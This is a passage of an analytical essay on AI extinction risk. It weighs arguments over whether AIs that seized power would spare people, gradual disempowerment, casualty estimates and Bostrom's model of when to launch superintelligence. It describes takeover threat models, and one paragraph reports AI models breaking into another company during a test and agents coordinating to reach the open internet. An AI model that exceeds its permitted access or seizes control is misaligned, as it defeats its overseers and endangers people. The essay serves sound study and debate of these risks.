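Even estimates that are only about extinction can be hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites one researcher who puts the risk at about 50 per cent without saying by when, and another who reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to a Bloomberg article summarised by Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute asks instead about the chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's people. Such a disaster could leave more than seven billion people alive and in charge of their own affairs.

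### Why an AI might spare people

If AIs seized control and built power stations and factories as fast as they could, the waste heat and pollution could make the Earth uninhabitable. But the AIs would give up little by holding back enough to keep people alive. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that doing so would slow their expansion by less than a month. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so any delay loses some resources, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of what the AIs could eventually use. Keeping people only as uploads might reduce it to as little as a trillionth.

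An AI would therefore need to care about people only very slightly to let them live, where "care" means that its goals give some weight to their survival. Christiano makes this argument in a reply posted under *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He says that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on things most of them hardly care about, such as respecting gods they don't believe in. He sees many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, and doesn't think anybody knows enough about the psychology of advanced AI to rule them all out.

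The AIs might also spare people to earn a reward from someone else. If they later met aliens who valued humanity, they could sell the aliens a living population. Christiano suggests that a civilisation that had kept control of its own AIs might run simulations in which an AI seems to have defeated its makers, and then reward the AIs that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. This reason is very speculative, but it wouldn't have to be strong, because sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources.

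### Why a small cost may still be too much

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works with Soares, attacks a cruder version of the argument in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. In this version, which some AI enthusiasts hold, superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. To keep the Earth lit, they would have to leave a gap and give up about half a billionth of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it, and Yudkowsky argues that AIs likewise wouldn't leave the gap unless they wanted to.

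Yudkowsky also doubts that people could pay for their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. To make thirty hot dogs and thirty buns each without trading, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps thirty buns for fifteen hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45. But the example assumes that Sylvania goes on existing, so it doesn't show that Freedonia would gain more from trading with the Sylvanians than from taking their land. People's work might also be worth less than the sunlight they need, just as horses could still pull carts after the invention of the car, but their work was often worth less than their hay.

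Soares notes that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them, and agrees that an AI that liked having people around would not kill people. He thinks that making an AI care about humans even slightly is almost as hard as making it share human values in general. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the online companion to his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. Soares adds that an indifferent AI would have a reason to kill people, since anyone who has built one superintelligence might build a rival. One reader replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to guard each person, using a trivial amount of its resources.

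The two sides agree that an AI that cared about people could easily keep them alive, and that the size of the solar system wouldn't protect them from one that didn't. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care even slightly. Yudkowsky says that even if Arnault threw away his whole fortune in random gifts of $77, he would be unlikely to pay for any particular thing. That is true, but an AI's goals would be more likely to involve people than some random thing, because people would have built it and trained it largely on their own writing.

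However, an AI's goals might involve humans in the wrong way. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something *like* humans and replace us with an improved copy. He compares this to people who preserve a forest but alter it so that the animals no longer suffer.

The word "slight" can also be misleading, because a billionth of everything an AI could ever reach might be several whole galaxies. An AI that always wanted more paperclips could make an enormous number out of those galaxies, so it would spare people only if it valued them more than all those paperclips. The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes a tiny share of its resources works much better for an AI that has many desires and is nearly satisfied on most of them.

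### How many people might die

Greenblatt has tried to quantify what would happen to the people alive at the time if AIs with aims their developers did not intend seized effectively all power. He lists three ways those people might die.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction from this cause |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth destroys what people need to live | 15 per cent |
| AIs kill people in order to win or keep power | 5 per cent |
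| AIs want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4 per cent |

He rounds the total probability that a takeover would kill everyone to 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. By these estimates, a takeover would kill about half of all people on average.

The figure for industrial growth depends mostly on whether the AIs would spare people out of slight concern for them. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs care at least slightly, and a 20 per cent chance that slight concern isn't enough. That gives a chance of about 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8) that people are spared for this reason. He raises that a little because the AIs might care a great deal, or might not want to expand quickly.

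Christiano gives several reasons why AIs' slight concern for humans might not protect them. The AIs may be impatient, so a month's delay matters much more to them than to a patient planner. They may also never get round to protecting people, just as many people would be pleased to send an old teacher a postcard but never do, though it would cost almost nothing. Or several AIs may be competing, and any that slowed down to protect people would fall behind. An AI that waited a few days alone might lose the war, even though the AIs would together lose almost nothing if they all waited. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

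Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He puts the chance that an AI would care at least slightly about humans at 85 per cent, but a reader who accepted the outline of his reasoning put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using the reader's figure lowers the chance that slight concern exists and is enough to keep humans alive from about 70 per cent to about 10. Changing this one estimate can therefore make humans more likely to die than to survive.

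Greenblatt's definition of death also matters, because it means the chance of biological extinction could be higher or lower than his 25 per cent. He counts people as alive if the AIs upload them with their consent, and as dead if the AIs upload them against their will. If the AIs offered everybody a place in a computer and everybody gladly accepted, he would record no deaths, although *Homo sapiens* would have disappeared. Marta would call this a triumph, even though it is extinction by the biological definition. If the AIs instead rewired everyone's brain without consent and turned them into very different people, Greenblatt would count them all as dead, although *Homo sapiens* would still exist.

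His figures also show that a survey question that pools extinction with disempowerment can conceal very different estimates of extinction. If a researcher who answered 10 per cent were thinking only of takeovers like these, and agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow, her answer would mean 2.5 per cent for extinction and 7.5 per cent for disempowerment. If she agreed with the more pessimistic reader, most of the 10 per cent would be for extinction.

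### Losing control without a takeover

AIs might also end up in control without seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because voters, strikers and shoppers deliberately put some pressure on them. But these systems have also always needed people in order to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more than we notice, because we have never seen what happens without it.

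A café serves a customer because she has money, and she has money because somebody needs her work. Workers receive about 60 per cent of America's national output. If AIs could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, a firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. Young people would see little point in training for jobs that machines were about to take, so employers would have even less reason to hire them. As wages dwindled, firms would earn less by selling to people and more by selling to other automated firms.

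Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could be disempowered. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive payments from the state, but the economy responds less and less to what they want. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford to eat even though the economy is booming.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas that kill everyone who holds them, such as a sect's belief that its members should starve themselves, have tended to die out with their believers. If AIs wrote most of what people read and passed ideas on to each other, a harmful idea could keep spreading whatever it did to the people who believed it. People might not resist, because AI companions could offer them more patience and affection than their neighbours do.

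States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and employed AI police would need very little from its citizens, and it might be able to stop a protest before people gathered.

Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with relying on the state to make up for what people lose in the economy, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. They argue that people would then depend for their food on a state that no longer needed them. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so people who lost influence in one area would find it harder to keep it in others.

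They conclude that this process "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because people need a lot of resources to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path, from AI that replaces workers to people who can't afford basic necessities. This explains how a great many people could die better than it explains how everyone could, since people who can't afford to buy food may still be able to grow it. For extinction, the machines would also have to take or ruin the land.

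The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, supplies that step. He expects automated industries to become able to sustain one another without human customers, and then to destroy humanity through pollution, using up resources or war. He puts the chance of this at 50 per cent, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* said in a survey response published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center that disempowerment and extinction, whether sudden or gradual, could be more likely than not. These are personal judgements, and the argument about wages and taxes doesn't establish probabilities anywhere near that high.

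Forecasts that consider only sudden disasters leave out gradual disempowerment. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a sudden AI catastrophe and that 30 per cent of such catastrophes end in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. The chance of reaching one of those outcomes through a catastrophe is then 3 per cent. If 5 per cent of the futures without a catastrophe end in gradual disempowerment, they add another 4.5 per cent. More than half of the 7.5 per cent total would then come from futures without a sudden catastrophe.

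### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues imagine a society sliding towards disaster, with each change speeding up the next and hardly any opposition to slow it down. But people who lose their jobs or their influence organise, and they can change what governments and companies do. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička also thinks people may react long before AI can replace them. The expectation that AI will take over could itself cause upheaval, just as a bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money.

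Jedlička is right that the process isn't inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop it, but they mainly list reasons why that would be difficult. But he shows only that people would resist, not that they would win. Timing would matter a great deal, because a general strike can bring down a government that needs workers but not one that has replaced them.

Other sceptics doubt that AI will ever be able to take control. The computer scientist Yann LeCun told Axios that any estimate is a wild guess, but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison reassures only people who think nuclear war is unlikely, but there are arguments for his view. Sienicki and Sienicki note that many of the scenarios depend on abilities that no AI has yet demonstrated. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that some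 AI systems can already modify themselves in ways that help them make further modifications, but that this doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. An AI trying to take control would also need chips, electricity and repairs, and for now people provide all of these. A takeover could fail at any step, and people would be trying to stop it.

Recent events have weakened one sceptical argument, that AIs only do what their developers tell them to. According to Insider.gr, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Later reports said that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to get access to the open internet. Breaking into a company is still far easier than holding power against every government on Earth. The sceptics may be right that no AI will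 manage that, but they can't base their confidence on the obedience of today's systems.

### Living at the machines' discretion

If AIs took control and let people live, how long people survived would depend on why the AIs had spared them, which people might never learn. Greenblatt mentions that AIs might avoid killing people to keep human allies during a takeover. That reason would disappear once the takeover was complete. If the AIs were keeping people to sell to aliens, they might stop after searching enough of the galaxy without finding a buyer. Real concern for people would protect them better, but only as long as the AIs' goals stayed the same.

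If there were a 2 per cent chance each century that the AIs stopped protecting people, and everyone died when they did, humanity would have about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 5,000 years. Greenblatt's estimate would leave out most of this risk, because he counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover.

The yearly danger could also be much lower than today. AIs that wanted people to live could cure new diseases, deflect asteroids and prevent wars. If they could also copy their goals without error, as in a locked-in political order, they might keep doing this for millions of years. People would still be in danger if the AIs changed their minds. People today also depend on decisions they don't make, such as whether a president launches nuclear missiles, but voters can remove a president, officers can refuse to fire, and other countries can negotiate. Under permanent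 disempowerment, nobody would have any such means of changing the decision.

How much survival would change depends on what one feared. If Marta's friend mainly wants his two daughters to live, it makes an enormous difference whether the AIs kill them. It matters less to somebody who hopes that humanity will fill the galaxy with great civilisations, because the AIs would have the galaxy either way. Soares says he is mostly concerned with making the future of the universe wonderful, so he hasn't thought much about whether people might survive in some small corner of it. A reader objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, and that nobody should tell them they will almost certainly die unless the evidence supports it. The reader was right, since a warning that humanity will lose the galaxy may be just as serious but doesn't tell people that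 they will die.

Comfort would not remove the loss either. Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, whose food and housing come from systems they neither understand nor influence. Unlike Kojève's contented animals, these people could still talk, and could tell each other they would rather decide things for themselves. By Bostrom's definition, their situation would be an existential catastrophe if it permanently prevented humanity from achieving most of its potential.

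But people living under AI control could not be sure it was permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a low estimated chance of recovery doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. The AIs might break down or come into conflict, or people might find a new way to bargain with them. Most such opportunities would probably never arise, but people would have to be alive to use one that did.

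## Can the hope of a better life justify risking extinction?

Most people now alive will die before any post-historical future arrives, unless it arrives soon. If superintelligence could cure ageing, delaying it to make it safer would protect humanity but deprive many people of their only chance of a much longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk of extinction that chance would be worth, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient who will die without it than like Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

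### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that people now alive would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.

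Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be

(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent

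If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the thresholds would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 per cent.

These results are averages. Launching could raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56 while leaving a 96 per cent chance that everyone died before the next day. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and his later models allow for this.

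### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. If launching today carried a 50 per cent risk, and research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk would be 45 per cent after one year and 40.5 per cent after two. But if people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 per cent of them would die during each year of waiting.

Waiting makes sense until the year's research saves fewer people than the year's ordinary deaths cost. In this example the two balance when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would then remove nearly two percentage points of risk, but about two in every 100 people would miss a launch that would have succeeded. Bostrom's general formula for the best delay is

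*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105. With *p* = 0.5, *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the best delay is 9.4 years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then adds other considerations one at a time in its tables. The delays below are Bostrom's, for the same starting risk and rate of progress, and the last column follows from them.

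| What the model takes into account | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | 9.4 years | 19 per cent |
| Later years count less, by 3 per cent a year | 11.3 years | 15 per cent |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25 per cent |
| Extra years also matter less in a longer life | 8.4 years | 21 per cent |

Discounting has a larger effect than the second row suggests. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now, so most of the 1,400 years hardly count. In the choice between launching today and never launching, this lowers the threshold from 97 to 44 per cent. Doubling the quality of the later life raises it to 72 per cent. The better life also gives an impatient person a reason to want the launch sooner, because that life is worth less to her the longer she waits for it.

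The best delay also depends on how dangerous a launch would be today and how quickly research helps. These figures come from the version with all the adjustments.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5 per cent risk today | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1 per cent | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
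| 10 per cent | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50 per cent | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |

If the risk starts at 50 per cent, people should wait longest when research makes moderate progress. Waiting achieves nothing if research makes no progress, and a short wait gains most of the benefit if research halves the risk every year. Some of the longest delays are odd in a model that counts only existing people. For example, with an 80 per cent risk that falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is about 123 years, by which time practically everyone the model counts would be dead.

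Bostrom also considers a version in which research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, they need five years to build AGI, and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then. It then falls by 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for another year, before progress slows down. A risk that started at 50 per cent would be about 30 per cent when AGI arrived and 15 per cent when progress slowed. In the model, the best time to launch is then, after a pause of 1.3 years.

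In the model, it is often best for developers to build AGI faster if they can. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch, an approach Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch comes four years earlier than if they had taken five years to build it and then paused for the best length of time. Hurrying raises the risk at launch from about 8 to 10 per cent. With eight billion people alive, the extra risk amounts to about 180 million expected deaths, but at today's rate some 250 million people would die during those four years.

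The advice depends on an assumed burst of progress. Developers would also have to be willing to pause just when they had something enormously valuable to sell. Bostrom says tests help only if people let the results affect their decision. In his model of testing, a system with a 20 per cent risk fails each test only 20 per cent of the time, so a pass doesn't show it is safe.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

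Individuals differ widely from the average of 40 years. An 80-year-old with eight years left has much less to lose than a 20-year-old with 60. If superintelligence added 20 years to each of their lives, launching would raise the older person's life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 71 per cent, but the younger person's only if the risk were below 25 per cent. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, and that the sick and the poor should also tend to want an earlier launch. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore usually favour a shorter delay than the averages suggest.

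One reason to reject this is the view that about seventy years make a full life. On that view, a 75-year-old would gain little from living longer, and a launch would threaten children who had not yet had their share. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence could change. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people want to go on living after 70, though it can't show that they would want another thousand years.

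The model also assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the long life, which some readers of the paper doubted. Suppose only one person in ten could get the treatment, and everyone else still had 40 years. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching would therefore raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

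Another reader noticed that Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The first model would then treat a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Hardly anyone would approve of the second launch. Yet the reader pointed out that anyone who cares at all about future generations should find it the lesser evil, because some 240 million survivors could rebuild.

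Bostrom answered that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both distinctions are reasonable, but the objection to unequal outcomes is only a reason against the launch that spares 3 per cent. It doesn't support the launch that may spare nobody, since it would be strange to prefer that everyone die because that outcome is equal.

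The same footnote matters if advanced AI might leave people alive. Bostrom suggests that, on his assumptions, people could tolerate even a 100 per cent chance of misaligned superintelligence, because it might not kill everyone. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people, well below the 97 per cent threshold. But that threshold assumes that the survivors receive 1,400 good years, and AIs that had seized power might not give them anything like that.

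### What people want besides years

Bostrom says that he has left out a great deal. He considers only existing people, so he gives no value to future generations or to the continuation of humanity. He also sets aside digital minds and other matters that most people would find outlandish. He says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy without further argument, and in the version he posted online, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

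The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds these disclaimers inadequate and accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Politicians may remember that a famous expert on extinction recommended hurrying, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made the same prediction, and Bostrom conceded that it was plausible. The wording gives them some support, since one version of the paper calls it "clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the other calls it only "plausible".

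Häggström is less fair when he attacks the idea of launching at a 95 per cent risk. That recommendation appears only in Bostrom's basic model, and only if safety research achieves nothing. With 3 per cent discounting in the same model, the recommendation is never to launch at that risk.

The commenter's complaint about preferences is stronger. People want things other than more years of life for themselves, and he mentioned happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay but concern for elderly parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also thought AI might help people understand the world, which already contains plenty of devices they can't explain. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk.

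That last wish matters most here, and it has no obvious opposite to cancel it. Some people may hope that somebody will still be playing chess in 500 years, but few, if any, hope that nobody will. A study of one moral view can legitimately leave such hopes out, but then it cannot show what existing people should want, even if only their wishes count.

Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. They would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. If ten generations in a row had each run a 20 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would have had only about an 11 per cent chance of surviving to today. Bostrom could reply that no earlier generation had a realistic prospect of curing ageing. But even if one had, it is hard to believe that it would have been entitled to take that gamble without considering us.

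Bostrom defends the calculation by saying that he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people matter. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, so it is worth finding out what it implies. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but if the view is only one part, a reader needs to know how much weight to give it before drawing any conclusion about when to launch.

### Who consents to the operation?

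Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He considers it too demanding to require everybody on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban. But he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's people before doing something so momentous.

Bostrom told the commenter that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want someone to work out the risks for her. In his view, analysing the consequences doesn't settle who should decide. He also expects the real decision to come from processes far from morally ideal, so he wants to know how people might nudge it.

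He is right that the calculation and the decision are separate. But his analogy makes them easy to confuse, because a surgeon operates on one patient, who can refuse. A company that launched superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused and children too young to be asked. Majority support would make the launch more legitimate, but if 60 per cent of people voted for a launch with a 20 per cent risk, more than three billion others would still face that risk without having agreed to it.

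A ban would also impose a choice on people, since a patient who wanted to take the risk would die without the chance. Bostrom lists many ways that attempts to pause could go wrong. Development might move to secret military programmes, or governments might build controls that turned into a tyranny. Better chips could also accumulate during a pause and make progress explosive afterwards. He prefers that a leading developer use its own lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. These dangers depend on how people carry out a pause, so they are reasons to design one carefully, but they don't reduce the risk of launching.

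### Would the long-lived person still be you?

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years assumes rejuvenated bodies. Marta would live as an upload, which is a much deeper change, and she may not be sure that the upload would be her. A fixed discount for this doubt makes surprisingly little difference because the added life is so long. Suppose she counts each of the 1,360 added years as half a year. A successful launch is then worth 40 + 680 = 720 years to her, and the threshold is 1 − 40/720, or about 94 per cent. Even if she counted each added year at only 3 per cent of its value, the threshold would still be about 50 per cent.

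If the added life were only 20 years, counting it at half its value would lower the threshold from 33 to 20 per cent. If uploading might end her life, she could also lose her original 40 years. With a 50 per cent chance that the upload wouldn't be her, 60 years would be worth only 30 to her, so she should refuse even if the launch carried no risk of extinction.

Her doubt might also grow with time. She may be sure that the person who wakes up after the treatment is her, but feel little connection to someone with her name a thousand years later who remembers none of her friends. Suppose her concern for her future self halves every 50 years. The long life is then worth about 69 years and the ordinary one about 26, so the threshold falls to around 62 per cent. This doubt matters much more than a fixed discount because it removes most of the value of the long life's extra years, which produced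 the 97 per cent.

The quality of the life matters in the same way. If Kojève's contented animals lived for 1,400 years and felt as well as people do now, then under Bostrom's first model it would be worth risking up to a 97 per cent chance of extinction to become like them. Someone who thought a year of such a life was worth a tenth of a human year would accept a risk of up to 71 per cent. Someone who thought the animal would not be her should not risk anything for it.

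### Counting the people who come later

The best delay is much longer if future generations count. Suppose again that launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If only existing people count, the best delay is 9.4 years, with a 19 per cent risk at launch. For someone who only wants humanity to survive, and who puts the yearly risk from other dangers at 0.2 per cent as before, the best delay is about 31 years, with a risk at launch of just under 2 per cent.

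Waiting harms humanity much less than it harms existing people, because ordinary deaths don't end the species. But at today's rate, nearly two billion people would die of ordinary causes during those 31 years, and their deaths count for nothing under the view that supports waiting.

Even a modest concern for future generations makes a large difference. In Bostrom's basic model, a person willing to give up a tenth of her life expectancy for their sake could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

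In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, since waiting is dangerous too. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks. A worrying consequence is that safety research could lead a developer to launch sooner. Suppose a developer would launch at a 20 per cent risk but not at 30 per cent. If researchers give him a technique that lowers the risk from 30 to 20 per cent, he launches this year. Without it, he would have waited, and the danger might have fallen further before anybody launched.

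### A better future or a safer one?

The examples so far treat survival as the main thing that future generations need. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that how good the future is deserves about as much attention as whether there is one. The essay opens a series from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It treats the expected value of the future as a product:

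value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

Forethought's *Supplement* defines Surviving as the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing as the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that a failure to survive includes any event that locks in a future worth almost nothing, even if people are still alive. A permanent and miserable tyranny would therefore count as a failure to survive.

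In the main example, people have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the future if they survive is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8 per cent of the best. Removing all the risk to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of two points. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* points out that the second gain is 36 times larger. Raising the value of the future if people survive from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

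The example depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. If somebody thinks a peaceful and prosperous world would be 90 per cent as good as the best possible one, removing the risk adds 18 points and perfecting the future adds only eight. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much better than such a world the future could be. A utilitarian who imagines galaxies full of blissful minds will think a comfortable Earth achieves almost nothing. Marta's friend might consider it a triumph if everyone on Earth had a decent life, and see no reason to compare that with a future spread across galaxies.

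Forethought's *Better Futures* also assumes that the future is worth having on average, so that raising the chance of survival does good. If the future contained more suffering than happiness, the same formula would imply that raising that chance did harm, but work to improve the future would still help.

*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* argues that a project can matter without making survival more likely, because it can change how good the future is if humanity survives. This answers a common argument for concentrating on extinction, which is that if survival makes the future immensely valuable and extinction makes it worth nothing, a project matters only to the extent that it makes survival more likely. A campaign for the welfare of digital minds, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction and still affect trillions of lives.

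However, the size of a problem doesn't determine how much good people can do by working on it. In the main example, reducing the risk of not surviving from 20 to 19 per cent adds a tenth of a point, as does improving the future from 10 to 10.125 per cent of the best. People know several things they could do about an engineered virus, such as checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences, but it is much less clear what they could do this year to make the next million years even slightly better.

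MacAskill accepts that flourishing is probably less tractable, so the same amount of work makes less progress. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he calls this the strongest argument against his view. He thinks the problem's larger scale and the small number of people working on it make up for this. The small number is a plausible reason because the first few people to study a problem can often find easy improvements. But the field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress.

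Survival also deserves some priority because nobody can try again if humanity goes extinct and leaves no successors, whereas people in a mediocre world can improve it later. Somebody who is unsure what a good future looks like therefore has a reason to keep people alive and let them find out. This reason is weaker if AI lets a government lock in the mediocre world, because nobody could fix its mistakes after the lock-in.

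### An offer of life after history

Suppose that a developer could launch superintelligence today with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, or in 20 years with a 2 per cent chance. If it worked, everyone would become an upload in a peaceful world with nothing left to fight over. The table compares the two dates. The comparison for humanity's survival again includes a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The comparison for existing people doesn't add that risk, because their 40-year life expectancy already includes it.

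| What someone cares about | Launch today | Launch in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people's years of life, if success gives them 1,400 | 1,120 years each | 848 years each |
| Existing people's years of life, if success gives them 60 | 48 years each | 51 years each |
| Humanity's chance of surviving | 80 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Value of the future, if it is worth 10 per cent of the best | 8 per cent | 9.4 per cent |

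Only the first row favours launching today. In the last row, launching today would be better if it led to a future worth more than about 12 per cent of the best. But delay seems more likely to improve the future, since people with 20 years to prepare could argue about what kind of uploads they wanted to be and which decisions to leave open. Under Forethought's approach, they therefore have a reason to use the delay for more than safety research.

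Marta might accept the offer today. Her friend might refuse on either date if he thinks uploads would not continue the humanity he cares about. He could also fairly object that nobody had asked him. But suppose he came to trust uploading. Waiting would raise his two daughters' chance of the long life from 80 per cent to more than 90, because they would very probably live through the next 20 years. His mother, who is 85, would almost certainly die before a delayed launch.
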